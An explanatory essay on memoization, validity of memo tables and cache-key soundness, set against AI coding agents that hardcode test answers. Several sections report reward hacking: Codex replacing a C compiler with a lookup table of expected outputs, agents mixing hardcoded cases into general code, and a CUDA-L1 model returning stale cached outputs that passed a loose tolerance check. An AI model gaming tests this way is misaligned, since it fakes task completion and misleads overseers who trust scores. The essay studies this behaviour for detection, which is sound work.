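# Memoization and caching versus hardcoded answers in AI-written code

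## How programs store answers, and how AI-written code is graded

Memoization speeds up a program by storing a function's result the first time it is computed and returning the stored result when the same input comes up again. A hardcoded answer is also a stored result, but the program's author wrote it into the source code as a literal value for a particular input. Textbooks teach memoization, but writing a program that hardcodes the answers to its own tests is cheating, and AI systems that write code sometimes do this.

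A memoized program and a hardcoded one can look the same when they return an answer. For example, two programs might return Fibonacci numbers, the sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The memoized program has already calculated the number at position 30 (counting from zero) and stored it in a table. The hardcoded program has the same entry in its table because its author knew that a test would use the input 30 and typed the answer in. Given that input, both programs look up the answer and return 832,040 without doing any arithmetic. One proposed way to tell them apart, the origin test, checks where the table's contents came from.

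### Keys, hits and misses

A function is a piece of code that takes an input and returns a result. A table of stored results pairs inputs with results, and the key is what the program compares to decide whether a stored result applies to the current input. For Fibonacci, the key is the number n. A lookup is a hit if the table holds a result for the key and a miss if it does not. After a miss, the program uses its general path, the part that computes the answer for any valid input without looking it up. A cache is any store of earlier results that a program keeps for reuse, and a memo table is a cache that memoization builds up as the program runs. Hardware works on the same principle, and FOLDOC's *memo function* notes that many computers have a cache for recently accessed memory locations.

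The plainest general path for Fibonacci copies the definition:

```
def fib(n):
    if n < 2:
        return n
    return fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)
```

This is correct and extremely slow, because every call with an input of 2 or more sets off two further calls. Let C(n) be the number of calls that fib(n) causes, including the call itself. Then C(0) = C(1) = 1, since those inputs return at once, and for larger n

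C(n) = C(n − 1) + C(n − 2) + 1.

These are called the Leonardo numbers, and MathWorld's *Leonardo Number* gives the closed form 2F(n + 1) − 1, where F(n) is the nth Fibonacci number. F(31) is 1,346,269, so C(30) is 2,692,537. The program in Programming Praxis' *Leonardo Numbers* (2015) prints the same value for n = 30. Slightly more than half of the C(30) calls only return 0 or 1.

The memoized version puts a table in front of the same general path:

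```
table = {}

def fib(n):
    if n in table:
        return table[n]                     # hit
    if n < 2:
        result = n                          # miss
    else:
        result = fib(n - 1) + fib(n - 2)    # miss
    table[n] = result
    return result
```

For example, if the table starts empty, fib(5) misses and calls fib(4), which misses and calls fib(3), and so on down to fib(1) and fib(0). Each of the six inputs misses once, and the program adds its result to the table as soon as it is ready. As these calls return, fib(3) calls fib(1), fib(4) calls fib(2), and fib(5) calls fib(3), and all three calls are hits. This takes nine calls in total, while plain recursion takes fifteen.

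For n = 30, the same reasoning gives 59 calls. Each of the 29 inputs from 2 to 30 misses once and makes two further calls, and the original call brings the total to 2 × 29 + 1. Of these calls, 31 are misses and 28 are hits. Requesting fib(30) again in the same run takes one call.

| n | Calls by plain recursion | Calls with a memo table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 9 |
| 10 | 177 | 19 |
| 20 | 21,891 | 39 |
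| 30 | 2,692,537 | 59 |
| 40 | 331,160,281 | 79 |

Memoization saves work only when a program repeats the same calls. Stanford's course handout *Memoization* (2019) shows how often this happens in plain fib(40), which calls fib(39) once, fib(38) twice, fib(37) three times, fib(36) five times, and, further down, fib(33) 21 times. All 21 of those calls compute the same number from scratch, which a program with a memo table would do only once. The handout warns that memoization helps little when calls seldom repeat, as in a function that lists all the orderings of a set.

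Memoization also uses memory. Hughes (1985), in *Lazy Memo-functions*, gives Fibonacci as the classic case for memoization but points out that an ordinary memo table only grows, because the system cannot determine which rows it will need again. As a result, an otherwise harmless program can run out of space.

### Michie's rule part and rote part

Hughes credits memoization to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence at Edinburgh. Michie's 1968 *Nature* paper, *"Memo" Functions and Machine Learning*, presented it as a form of learning: a computer could use experience to make its own programs more efficient while they ran. Samuel had already described "rote learning" in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). His program saved board positions from play together with their computed scores. Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, says this method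 would now be called memoization.

Robin Popplestone, who wrote the routines that Michie used, summarised the paper thirty years later with long quotations. According to Popplestone (1998), *'Memo' Functions and Machine Learning* starts by distinguishing a mathematical function from both the procedure that evaluates it and a table of its values. Factorial is the same function whether someone multiplies the numbers out or reads the result off a printed list. Michie therefore proposed that every function in a programming language should have a "rule part", which is a computational procedure, and a "rote part", which is a lookup table. Each time, the machine would choose internally whether to use the rule, the rote or a blend of the two, depending on which was more expedient.

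The two parts could also affect each other. In the interaction that became standard, "each evaluation by rule adds a fresh entry to the rote". Michie gave the example of a person who has to work out highest common factors on request and starts a card index of the results. In POP-2, the programming language he and Popplestone used, one line of code attached such an index to the factorial function, with room for 100 entries.

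But Michie's scheme was broader than what programmers now call memoization. He also allowed the rule to modify itself to agree better with the contents of the rote. In his summary, Popplestone adds in square brackets that someone may have set up or modified the rote independently of the rule. He uses square brackets for his own remarks elsewhere, so this may be his gloss and not Michie's wording. It fits the proposal, though, because correcting a rule against a table that the rule alone had produced would make little sense. So the original idea seems to have allowed for a table whose answers came from somewhere other than the rule. In Michie's terms, a program that consists only of typed-in answers is a rote part with no rule part.

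### Grading by tests

This matters to the study of AI largely because people don't read all the code that models write. They mostly run it and look at the score. Developers train a model to write code partly by trial and error. They give it a task, run the program it produces, turn the outcome into a number called the reward, and adjust the model so that programs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. They also compare finished models on fixed sets of tasks, called benchmarks. In both cases the score usually comes from tests. In its simplest form, a test is an input together with the output that a correct program should return for it.

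Grading work on larger software takes more steps. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes its method in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). The team starts with a real change that resolved a reported issue in a public software project. It restores the project to its state before the change and has the model attempt the repair. A script then runs the tests and returns a single pass or fail result, which is used as the reward. Before using a script, the team checks that it fails on the unrepaired project and passes on the repaired one.

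Some tasks also score speed. KernelBench, for example, has 250 problems that involve writing efficient code for graphics processors. Stored answers have an added advantage in such tasks because looking up an answer is generally faster than computing it.

A program's specification states everything the program must do, including the range of inputs it must accept. Tests can only sample this. A specification for Fibonacci covers every whole number from zero up, while a test suite might try ten of them. Graders therefore often divide their tests into visible tests, which the model can see and use to find mistakes while it writes the code, and held-out tests, which the graders keep from the model and use only for grading. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) randomly held out 30% of the test cases for each problem, up to a limit of ten. They gave coding agents (models that can open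 files, run commands and revise their own work) a folder with the problem, a file of the remaining test cases and a script to run them, and did not tell the agents that any cases were missing.

Their benchmark measures reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the intended task. Hardcoding is one form of it. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) describes the usual sequence: the agent opens the file of test cases, finds the expected outputs next to their inputs, and writes code that returns those outputs for those inputs. Reading the file does not count as hacking in that study, and many honest programmers read the tests first.

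A table of hardcoded answers with one row per visible test can pass every visible test, because a test checks only a program's output and not how the program produced it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from its benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, which have an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests each. One task was to build a compiler for the language C, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. The agent, OpenAI's Codex, ran the visible test programs through the compiler already on the system and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, keyed by a hash of the source code, which is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Its "compiler" looked up the fingerprint and emitted code that wrote out the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

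Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking by exactly this difference,

Δ = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on held-out tests),

which here comes to 97 percentage points. Earlier in the same run Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent, which favoured whatever did best on the visible tests, chose the table over it. Training on such a score would push in the same direction, because, as *The Verification Horizon* explains, a reward for a wrong solution that happens to pass reinforces the behaviour that produced it.

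How often agents hardcode answers depends heavily on the tests. On 145 ordinary problems, Gabor and colleagues found hardcoded test cases in one solution by Codex, three by Anthropic's Claude Code and none by Google's Gemini CLI, all running on 2025 models. On nine further problems with defective tests, they found them in four solutions by Codex, three by Claude Code and two by Gemini CLI. Some of the defective tests accepted only one of several valid outputs. When that choice is arbitrary, an agent can hardly pass except by copying the expected output.

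Held-out tests catch a bare table, but they can misclassify other programs. An honest program can pass the visible tests and fail a held-out one because its author overlooked an unusual input, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) does not treat that pattern alone as evidence of reward hacking. Most of the large gaps in SpecBench also came from programs whose parts worked separately but failed in combination. Held-out tests can also miss hardcoding. Gabor and colleagues report that agents frequently combine it with a general algorithm, and such a program can pass many held-out tests because it does compute those answers.

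*Countdown-Code* also checks the code and flags solutions that copy specific values from the visible tests. This check is sensible, but banning all literal answers would go too far. Stanford's memoized Fibonacci, for example, legitimately starts by putting the results for 0 and 1 into the table by hand.

A real compiler could also answer from a table. Hughes suggested in 1985 that a programmer could memoize the main code-generating functions of an ordinary compiler, so that after each edit it would generate new code only for the parts that had changed and reuse stored code for the rest. Such a compiler, like the one Codex built, would return stored output when the source matches an entry. If a program looks up a stored result for the exact input, what decides whether it has done the task or only appeared to?

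## When a stored answer is correct

A stored result must at least match what the function would have returned. Proof-checking software requires an exact statement of this condition, and several groups that use such software to prove programs correct have settled on the same one.

### Valid tables

The graph of a function g is the set of all pairs (x, g(x)). For Fibonacci it contains (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 2) and so on without end. A memo table is a finite set of pairs, and Grimm, Maillard and colleagues (2017), in *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification*, call a table h valid for g when h is a subset of the graph of g:

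valid(h, g): for every pair (x, v) in h, v = g(x).

A table of stored answers is valid only for a particular function. One that holds (5, 5) and (30, 832040) is valid for the Fibonacci function of the previous section. Grimm and colleagues start their Fibonacci sequence with 1, 1 instead of 0, 1, so for their function the correct pair is (5, 8), not (5, 5).

Wimmer, Hu and Nipkow, in *Verified Memoization and Dynamic Programming*, call such a table "consistent" with the function. *A Verified Efficient Implementation of the Weighted Path Order* (2023) uses the term "valid dictionary" for a table whose keys are index numbers that stand for the inputs. To check a row, you convert the index back into the original input, apply the function to it, and compare the result with the stored value. This works because each index belongs to exactly one input. It would fail if the key left out part of what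 the result depends on.

The empty table is valid for every function, since it has no pair that could be wrong. Deleting pairs from a valid table also leaves a valid table. This eases the memory problem that Hughes described, because a program that runs short of space can delete any pairs and at worst has to recompute some results. Wimmer and colleagues rely on this in their system, where a lookup must never add a pair and an update may add only the new one, but both may drop old ones. They use this for problems such as edit distance, the fewest single-letter changes that turn one word into another. The usual method fills in a large grid of intermediate results, but a program can compute the distance while storing only the last two rows of the grid.

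### Why a memoized function equals the original

A valid table guarantees right answers on hits. Proving that a whole memoized program is correct also requires showing that the table stays valid as the program adds to it. Grimm and colleagues combine both requirements in one definition. They write that a memoized function f "computes" an ordinary function g if, for every input x and every table valid for g, running f on x with that table returns g(x) and leaves a table that is also valid for g.

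The memoized Fibonacci program from the previous section satisfies this for every input from zero up. Let g be the function the plain recursive version computes. We prove the claim by induction. Suppose it holds for all inputs smaller than n, and the memoized program receives n and a valid table h.

If h has a row for n, the program returns the stored value. That value is g(n), because h is valid, and the table does not change.

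If h has no row for n, and n is 0 or 1, the program returns n. The plain version also returns n, so the new row (n, n) is a true pair, and adding it to a valid table keeps the table valid.

If h has no row for n, and n is 2 or more, the program first calls itself on n − 1 with the table h. The claim already covers this smaller input, so the call returns g(n − 1) and leaves a valid table h₁. The program then calls itself on n − 2 with h₁. For the same reason, this call returns g(n − 2) and leaves a valid table h₂. The program returns g(n − 1) + g(n − 2), which is how the plain version computes g(n), and adds the true pair (n, g(n)) to h₂.

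A program usually begins with an empty table, which is valid. Its first call therefore returns the right value and leaves a valid table for the next call, and so on for as long as it runs. Here is the whole process for fib(3):

| Event | Rows in the table afterwards |
|---|---|
| fib(3) misses and calls fib(2) | none |
| fib(2) misses and calls fib(1) | none |
| fib(1) misses and returns 1 | (1, 1) |
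| fib(2) calls fib(0), which misses and returns 0 | (1, 1), (0, 0) |
| fib(2) adds 1 and 0 and returns 1 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2, 1) |
| fib(3) calls fib(1), which hits and returns 1 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2, 1) |
| fib(3) adds 1 and 1 and returns 2 | (1, 1), (0, 0), (2, 1), (3, 2) |

When fib(3) makes its second call, the table already has three rows, so a claim about empty tables alone would not cover that call. The claim has to cover every valid starting table, which is easy to miss. *Verified Dynamic Programming with Σ-types in Lean*, a tutorial for the proof assistant Lean, describes a first attempt to prove a memoized program correct by induction on the input. The attempt got stuck, and the tutorial attributes this to the lack of a claim that the table holds only correct values before and after each call.

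Grimm and colleagues prove the result once for a whole class of recursive functions. They write the function as a skeleton that never calls itself. When it needs the result for another input, it returns a request containing that input and instructions for continuing once the result is available. One piece of code answers these requests by plain recursion, and another uses a memo table. Every request has to be for a smaller input, so the process ends, and an induction much like the one above shows that both pieces of code always give the same answers.

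Wimmer and colleagues built a tool for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that takes an ordinary recursive function, writes the memoized version and proves that the two are equal. Verifying a memoized parsing algorithm took 1,000 lines of Isabelle in an earlier project that did it by hand, and 120 lines with the tool.

### Selective memoization

In the Fibonacci program the key is the whole input, so two calls with the same key are the same call. But comparing whole inputs can miss results that could be reused. In *Selective Memoization*, Acar, Blelloch and Harper (2011) give the example of a function f(x, y, z) whose result depends only on y if x is positive and only on z otherwise. A program that has computed f(7, 11, 20) could reuse the result for f(4, 11, 50), since x is positive in both and y is the same, but a table keyed by the whole input would not find it.

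Their solution is MFL, a small programming language in which a program records what it has examined and uses that record as the key. A memoized function receives its arguments as "resources", which are in effect sealed. If the program opens a resource completely, the resource's full value goes into the record. If it checks only which of two cases a value falls under, just the case is recorded. Splitting a pair into its halves adds nothing to the record, because both halves remain sealed. When the program reaches a return statement, it looks up the record in the function's memo table and evaluates the expression after "return" only if no row matches.

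That expression must not mention any resource that is still sealed, and the type checker rejects any program that breaks this rule before it runs. The result can therefore depend only on things that the program has opened or checked. All of these are in the key, so two calls that reach the table with the same key must have the same result. MFL also requires every value in a key to have a unique whole number as its index, so different values cannot be mistaken for one another. Because MFL is purely functional, no other part of the program can change a value after the function has read it.

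Acar and colleagues can then prove their soundness theorem. If a complete program passes the type checker, starts with no stored results, and finishes with the value v when it memoizes, then ordinary evaluation without memo tables also gives v. The proof is again an induction that carries a validity condition from step to step. This time the condition covers all the program's memo tables at once, and it requires each stored value to be the one that ordinary evaluation gives for the return expression belonging to its key.

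Acar and colleagues' proof for MFL includes a step that has no counterpart in the Fibonacci proof. An MFL program adds a row only where none exists, so they have to consider whether a row for the same key could have appeared while the program was computing the result. That could happen only if the program reached the same return statement again with the same key, but then it would loop forever and never produce a result to store.

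The theorem's guarantee applies to MFL and doesn't automatically carry over to other languages. Acar and colleagues also wrote a library that offers the same operations in Standard ML, whose compiler cannot distinguish resources from ordinary variables. The library therefore has to catch violations while the program runs, but the published implementation leaves out those checks for simplicity. With that implementation, a programmer who used a sealed argument by mistake could get back a result computed for a different input.

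### The condition in working code

Lattuada, Hance and colleagues (2023), in *Verus*, take another route and add proofs to Rust, a language that many programmers already use for operating systems and other low-level software. One of their examples memoizes a function called computation(), which takes no arguments, so its memo table needs only a single cell. The programmer states separately, as a specification called expected_result(), what the function should return, and Verus requires a proof that computation() does return it. The programmer then attaches a condition to the cell:

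cell = None, or cell = Some(expected_result()).

"None" means the program has not stored anything yet. This is Grimm and colleagues' validity condition for a table with at most one row, with the specification in place of a function.

In Verus, code that writes a value to the cell must come with a proof that the value satisfies the condition, so code that reads the cell may assume that it does. The memoized function therefore always returns expected_result(). On a hit, it can assume that the stored value is correct, and on a miss, Verus has already proved that computation() returns the correct value. Several parts of a program can share the cell safely, since none of them can store an incorrect value. Verus removes the specifications and proofs before it compiles the program, so they do not slow it down.

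The Lean tutorial attaches a proof to every row of its memo table. In its example puzzle, a coin marked n can be sold for n dollars or exchanged for three coins marked n/2, n/3 and n/4, each rounded down. A coin marked 12 is worth exchanging, because 6, 4 and 3 add up to 13. The row for 12 therefore holds the number 13 and a proof that the plain recursive solution returns 13 for input 12. A value can't be inserted without such a proof. The proof that had got stuck now takes only a few lines, because every result the program returns comes with its own proof.

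### True values from any source

A row can meet these conditions however it got into the table. Braibant, Jourdan and Monniaux (2013), in *Implementing and reasoning about hash-consed data structures in Coq*, describe the task as proving that the stored values match the results of the "would-be" function calls, which need never have taken place. If someone types (30, 832040) into the Fibonacci table before the program's first call, the table is valid. The induction above still covers this program, because it began with any valid table. Grimm and colleagues likewise let their packaged memoized functions start from any valid table, and a Verus programmer can create a cell with a value already in it if the value satisfies the condition.

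*Logical Reasoning for Higher-Order Functions with Local State* (2008) contains a proved example of a correct stored answer. Its memoized factorial function remembers one input and its result in two variables, which start as 0 and 1. No earlier call produced that pair, so the first cache entry is hardcoded. The proof confirms that 1 is the factorial of 0, then treats the pair like any other. Stanford's handout enters the rows for 0 and 1 in its Fibonacci table by hand, which is fine because those values are also correct.

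Where a row came from does affect how we can know that it is true. The induction shows that every row the general path has added is true, so nobody has to check those rows individually. Each typed-in row needs its own check, as the pair (0, 1) did. Once its rows have passed those checks, a typed-in table is as valid as one the general path filled.

To be correct, a memoized program needs a general path as well as valid stored answers, because the proof uses that path at every miss. The table that Codex built in place of a C compiler had no general path. Its rows were probably almost all true, since they recorded the output of a real compiler, so checking their validity would not have revealed that the general path was missing.

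### Agreeing with the code and agreeing with the specification

The function g in the definition is whatever the general path computes, including any mistakes. The Fibonacci code in the previous section returns n whenever n is less than 2. That line is meant for 0 and 1, but it also makes fib(−5) return −5. The earlier specification started at zero, so it didn't cover this input. Mathematicians often extend the sequence to negative positions by running the addition rule backwards, which gives F(−1) = F(1) − F(0) = 1, followed by −1, 2, −3 and 5. If the specification includes this extended sequence, the correct answer for −5 is 5, and the code is wrong.

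Memoization preserves the error. The program computes the result for −5 once, stores the pair (−5, −5), and returns the same wrong answer whenever it gets that input again, yet the table is valid. The soundness theorem of Acar and colleagues doesn't rule out this error, because it guarantees only that the memoized version returns what the plain version returns. Their Fibonacci example has the same line for inputs below 2.

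| Row | Agrees with the code | Agrees with the extended specification |
|---|---|---|
| (30, 832040) | yes | yes |
| (−5, −5) | yes | no |
| (−5, 5) | no | yes |

Someone who knew the right answer but did not repair the code would type in the last row. The row is correct by the specification but still makes the table invalid. The program would return 5 while the row was in the table and −5 after it was deleted, so deleting rows would no longer be harmless.

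A proof can aim at either kind of agreement. Arora, Komondoor and Ramalingam (2019), in *Checking Observational Purity of Procedures*, compare the two on a factorial procedure, factCache, that stores its latest result in a variable g and the matching input in lastN. One condition they consider is that g, once set, equals lastN!, the true factorial. To use it, a person has to work out what the procedure is meant to compute, and the proof software has to handle arithmetic such as n × (n − 1)! = n!. They prefer the condition that g equals lastN × factCache(lastN − 1), where factCache stands for whatever function the procedure itself computes. This condition is much easier to find because it nearly copies a line of the code. It is circular, because it mentions a function whose existence is part of what they want to prove, and much of their paper shows that the method is sound anyway.

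The easier condition also proves less. It shows that the procedure always returns the same result for the same input, which is enough to make memoizing it safe, but not that the result is the factorial. The procedure satisfies the condition even though it returns 1 for every negative number, and negative numbers have no factorial. If someone had typed a plus sign instead of the multiplication sign, the procedure would return 10 for an input of 4, when the factorial is 24, and a condition with the same plus sign would still hold. The condition that mentions lastN! would expose the mistake, but a single test might not, because both versions return 6 for an input of 3.

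Showing that the code matches the specification takes a second proof, which concerns only the general path. If s is the function that the specification describes, and g(x) = s(x) for every input that the program must accept, then every row of a valid table for those inputs is right, since v = g(x) = s(x). Grimm and colleagues first prove that the memoized Fibonacci function agrees with its skeleton run by plain recursion, and then that the skeleton agrees with the usual definition of the sequence. They found the second proof harder.

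The Verus example checks both kinds of agreement at once, because the condition on the cell refers to the specification and computation() has to meet that specification first. But the person who writes the specification can make mistakes. In the Lean tutorial, the specification is a short recursive program in which coins marked 8 or less are never worth exchanging. If the limit had been set to 20 by mistake, the table would store the wrong answer, 12, for a coin marked 12, and the proof would still be valid.

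This distinction matters for programs that combine hardcoded answers with a general algorithm, which Gabor and colleagues report that agents write. If the tests' expected outputs are right, a hardcoded answer can turn a failed test into a passed one only where the general algorithm returns something else, crashes or takes too long. So if an agent hardcodes answers because its algorithm gets those inputs wrong, the answers that raise its score are the ones that are not valid for its own code.

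## When two inputs count as the same

A program can fill its table entirely by its general path and still return wrong answers. This happens when the key leaves out something that the result depends on. The function below checks whether a number is a multiple of 3, but uses only the last digit as the key:

```
table = {}

def multiple_of_3(n):
    key = n % 10                      # last digit
    if key not in table:
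        table[key] = (n % 3 == 0)     # general path
    return table[key]
```

The call multiple_of_3(3) computes True and stores it under the key 3. The call multiple_of_3(13) then uses the same key, so it also returns True, although 13 is not a multiple of 3. In the opposite order, both calls return False. The general computation is correct each time it runs, and the code contains no hardcoded answers.

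The last digit would be an excellent key for a function that checks whether a number is even. Only that digit determines the answer, so ten rows would cover every whole number.

### Equal keys, equal results

Let k(x) be the key that a program derives from the input x, and g the function that its general path computes. After a miss, the program stores g(x) under k(x). If a later input y has the same key, the program returns g(x), which is right only if g(y) is the same. The key therefore has to satisfy this condition:

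if k(x) = k(y), then g(x) = g(y).

The soundness proofs in the previous section depend on this condition, and the type checker of the language MFL enforces it. Most languages have no such check, so programmers must ensure that the condition holds. *GRID* (2026), which describes a system for making language models write valid database queries, calls it the "cache-key soundness obligation". GRID caches which pieces of text the grammar allows next, and any two states with the same key must give byte-for-byte identical results. Its developers test this by replaying random cases with the cache on and off and comparing the output.

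Two inputs that give the same result don't have to share a key. If their keys differ, the program only does some work twice. Hall and Mayfield (1993), in *Improving the Performance of AI Software*, describe a function with two optional arguments. Five ways of writing the same call take up five rows in the table, because some spell out the default values and others leave them out or change the order.

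A key can also lose information by accident. By default, Perl's *Memoize* module makes the key by joining the arguments into one string, with a rarely used control character between them. If we write that character as "|", the arguments ("a|", "b") and ("a", "|b") both become "a||b", so the second call gets the first call's result.

Python's standard caching tool is lru_cache, which a programmer turns on by writing @lru_cache above a function. Its "typed" option stores results separately when arguments are equal but have different types. According to Python's *functools.rst*, the option applies only to the arguments themselves, not to their contents. With the option on, the number 42 stored as a Decimal and as a Fraction therefore gets two cache entries when it is the argument, but only one when it is inside a tuple. A cached function that returned the type of the number inside the tuple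 would give the wrong answer for whichever tuple came second.

Sometimes programmers want nearly equal inputs to share a result. *Improving Software Performance with Automatic Memoization* (Hall and McNamee, 1997) describes software for planning submarine operations, where two ways of calculating a position could differ in the tenth decimal place. The usual solution was to search the table for any stored input that was close enough. Hall and McNamee instead standardised the values before looking for an exact match, mainly because that search was slow.

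Standardising also gives more predictable answers if the general path receives the standardised value, as it does in Hall and Mayfield's version. Each table entry is then exactly what the function returns for the rounded input. With a "close enough" search, the answer for a position depends on which nearby position the program processed first.

### Hidden dependences

Many functions depend on something that is not among their arguments, such as a setting:

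```
currency = "EUR"

@lru_cache
def label(price):
    return f"{price} {currency}"

label(5)             # "5 EUR"
currency = "USD"
label(5)             # "5 EUR", should be "5 USD"
```

Here the problem is easy to see, but Hall and Mayfield warn that the dependence may be buried deep in another routine the function calls.

The time of day causes the same trouble. Perl's documentation includes a function that finds out who is on duty by reading the line of a data file that matches the current hour, such as the 15th line at 3:45 p.m. Its only argument is the type of problem, so a memoized version would keep returning the first person it found for each type. The documentation suggests adding the current hour to the key, but the result also depends on the file. If someone edits the duty list, the program keeps returning names from the old one.

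An example in Python's documentation has a similar weakness. It memoizes a function that downloads numbered documents from a website and returns "Not Found" if the server reports an error. lru_cache stores that result like any other, so after a brief server fault the program would keep returning "Not Found" for an existing document until the entry drops out of the cache.

It may be best not to store a result that changes too often. *bpo-44310* (rhettinger, 2021), an addition to Python's official FAQ, uses a weather station as an example. The rainfall on a past date is safe to cache, with the station, date and units in the key, but the current temperature is not, because a stored reading can be out of date.

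Stored answers from language models raise the same problem when the models answer from documents that people keep editing. In a test reported in *FinCacheServe* (2026), four versions of a cache did not check whether the documents had changed, and each returned 46 outdated answers. The version with the check returned none and still avoided 53% of the calls to the model. A more cautious method also returned none but avoided only 11%.

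### Objects that change after storage

A key can be complete when the program stores a result and become misleading later, because the argument itself has changed:

```
class Station:
    def __init__(self, number):
        self.number = number

@lru_cache
def rainfall(station, date):
    return look_up(station.number, date)

s = Station(7)
rainfall(s, "1 May")     # station 7
s.number = 8
rainfall(s, "1 May")     # still station 7
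```

By default, Python treats an object of this kind as equal only to itself. Since s is the same object in both calls, the second call is a hit. The fix rhettinger gives is to define equality by station number, so that changing the number causes a miss. Python also prevents the most common form of this mistake, since lru_cache does not accept ordinary lists as arguments.

The stored result can change too. Hall and Mayfield describe a function that returns a list of data and a caller that removes the largest and smallest entries. In Python, this might look as follows:

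```
@lru_cache
def raw_data():
    return [3, 9, 4, 7]

def trimmed():
    data = raw_data()
    data.remove(max(data))
    data.remove(min(data))
    return data

trimmed()                # [4, 7]
trimmed()                # [], should be [4, 7]
```

Without memoization, raw_data() builds a new list on each call, so the caller can change it safely. Once the function is memoized, it returns the list stored in the table, and any change the caller makes alters that stored list. A third call crashes because the list is empty by then and has no largest entry.

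The key is fine here. The row was correct when the general path added it, but another part of the program then made it wrong. The induction in the previous section relies on stored values not changing, which a purely functional language guarantees but Python doesn't. Returning a copy or an immutable list solves the problem.

### Saved tables and changed code

Programs can also save a table to disk and load it the next time they run. This saved a great deal of time in the submarine software. One module originally took 48 seconds. Ordinary optimisation and memoization brought this down to 2 seconds, and saved tables to a thousandth of a second. But the code may change between runs:

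```
table = load("tax.table")     # Monday's run saved {100: 20.0}

def rate():
    return 0.25               # returned 0.20 on Monday

def tax(price):
    if price not in table:
        table[price] = price * rate()
    return table[price]

tax(100)                      # 20.0, should be 25.0
```

The general path did compute the stored 20.0, but its code has since changed. Clearing the table whenever someone edits tax() would not help, because the change was in rate(). Hall and McNamee point out that the changed function may be several calls away.

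Their remedy is to recompute a percentage of the stored rows and warn the user about any differences. This works well when many rows are wrong. Suppose a table has 10,000 rows and the program rechecks 500 at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong row is over 99% if 100 rows are wrong, but only 5% if a single row is wrong.

Software build tools have the same problem with stored output. *Nix* (2026) gives the example of a file, main.c, that includes another, helper.h. Make doesn't read the source code, so it can't detect this dependency unless someone declares it. Without that declaration, Make keeps the old output for main.c when a programmer edits only helper.h. Upgrading the compiler can leave outdated output behind in the same way.

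After a language model is updated, its servers can reuse results from the old version if the cache key omits the model's version. These are intermediate results that the model computes as it reads a prompt, and several servers can store and share them. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) tests which details the key needs by having two servers that differ in one respect store the same documents, then looking for equal keys with different contents. This happened for 42 of 45 blocks of stored data when the key omitted the version, and for none when the key included it. Without the version in the key, a newly started server that read everything from a store filled by the old version reached an accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.92 when the version was included.

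### Memory addresses as keys

Comparing two long lists takes time, because the program may have to go through every element. Comparing their memory addresses, which are numbers that locate data in the machine, takes a single step. In the standard version of Python, id(xs) gives the address of xs:

```
table = {}

def total(xs):
    key = id(xs)
    if key not in table:
        table[key] = sum(xs)
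    return table[key]

xs = [1, 2, 3]
total(xs)            # 6
xs[0] = 10
total(xs)            # 6, should be 15
```

An address shows where a list is stored but not what it contains, so total() can return a wrong sum even if the program never changes a list. If the program discards xs, Python may put a new list at the same address, and total() would return the old list's sum for the new one.

In 1985, Hughes found a sound way to use addresses as keys. His "lazy memo-functions" reuse a result only if the new argument is at the same memory address as the old one. They compare simple values such as numbers directly. Two equal lists at different addresses count as different, so the program computes the result again, which wastes some time but does no harm.

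Comparing inputs by address is safe here partly because Hughes designed the method for purely functional languages, in which a program can't alter data after building it. These languages may postpone computing part of a list until the program needs it, but filling in that part doesn't change the list's value. So the address stands for one value as long as the list exists. The functions are also pure, so the same value always gives the same result.

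The remaining problem is that addresses get reused. In these languages, a garbage collector finds data that the program can no longer reach and frees the memory for new data. Hughes has the collector delete a row from the memo table when it frees that row's argument. He presents this as a way to save memory, but it also prevents a new list from receiving the result of an old one that had the same address. Some collectors also move data, and these rebuild the memo tables to match the new addresses.

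Python's lru_cache instead prevents address reuse by keeping its stored arguments in memory for as long as their cache entries exist. This uses more memory, and it doesn't help if the program changes an object in place, as the weather station example shows.

Address keys can handle inputs that a comparison of contents could not. Hughes's example is an endless list of ones, which a program can store as a single cell that points back to itself. Without memoization, a function that doubles every element would keep producing new cells for ever. With an address key, it detects after one step that it is back at the starting cell, and it returns a single cell containing 2 that also points back to itself.

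If a programmer wants equal lists to share a result, Hughes describes how to build data so that equal structures always have the same address. Before making a new cell, the program looks for an existing one with the same contents to reuse. *Efficient Symbolic Computation via Hash Consing* (2025) applies this technique to algebra software in the language Julia. Equal expressions become one object in memory, so memoization reliably treats them as the same input.

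### Result caching in CUDA-L1

An AI model came up with address keys in a setting with none of these protections. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write faster code for Nvidia's graphics processors, using the KernelBench problems. The reward was the reference code's running time divided by that of the model's code, so doubling the code's speed doubled the reward.

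During early training, some of the model's programs stored their outputs under the address of the input data:

```
cache_key = x.data_ptr()
if cache_key in self.cache:
    return self.cache[cache_key]
```

When new data arrived at an address the program had seen before, the program returned the output for the old data. The program had computed every row in this cache itself, but the answers were wrong for the new data. In Hughes's scheme, the garbage collector deletes a row when the data at its address changes, but nothing did that here.

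The correctness check should have caught this, and Li and colleagues report that only a few cases got through. Those cases passed because the check allowed a small difference at each position of the output. Some tolerance is necessary because computers round fractions, so two correct programs that add the same numbers in a different order may get slightly different results. But the tolerance can also let an old answer pass for a new input. If a task is to average a million random numbers between 0 and 1, the average will nearly always be within 0.002 of 0.5, so with a tolerance of 0.01, the answer for one set of numbers will pass for almost any other.

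Li and colleagues count code as correct if it matches the reference on 1,000 random inputs, and they consider the five used in earlier work too few. More inputs help when an old answer passes only some of the time. An old answer with a 90% chance of passing each independent check will pass all five 59% of the time, but will almost never pass all thousand. More inputs don't help with a task like the average above, where an old answer almost always passes.

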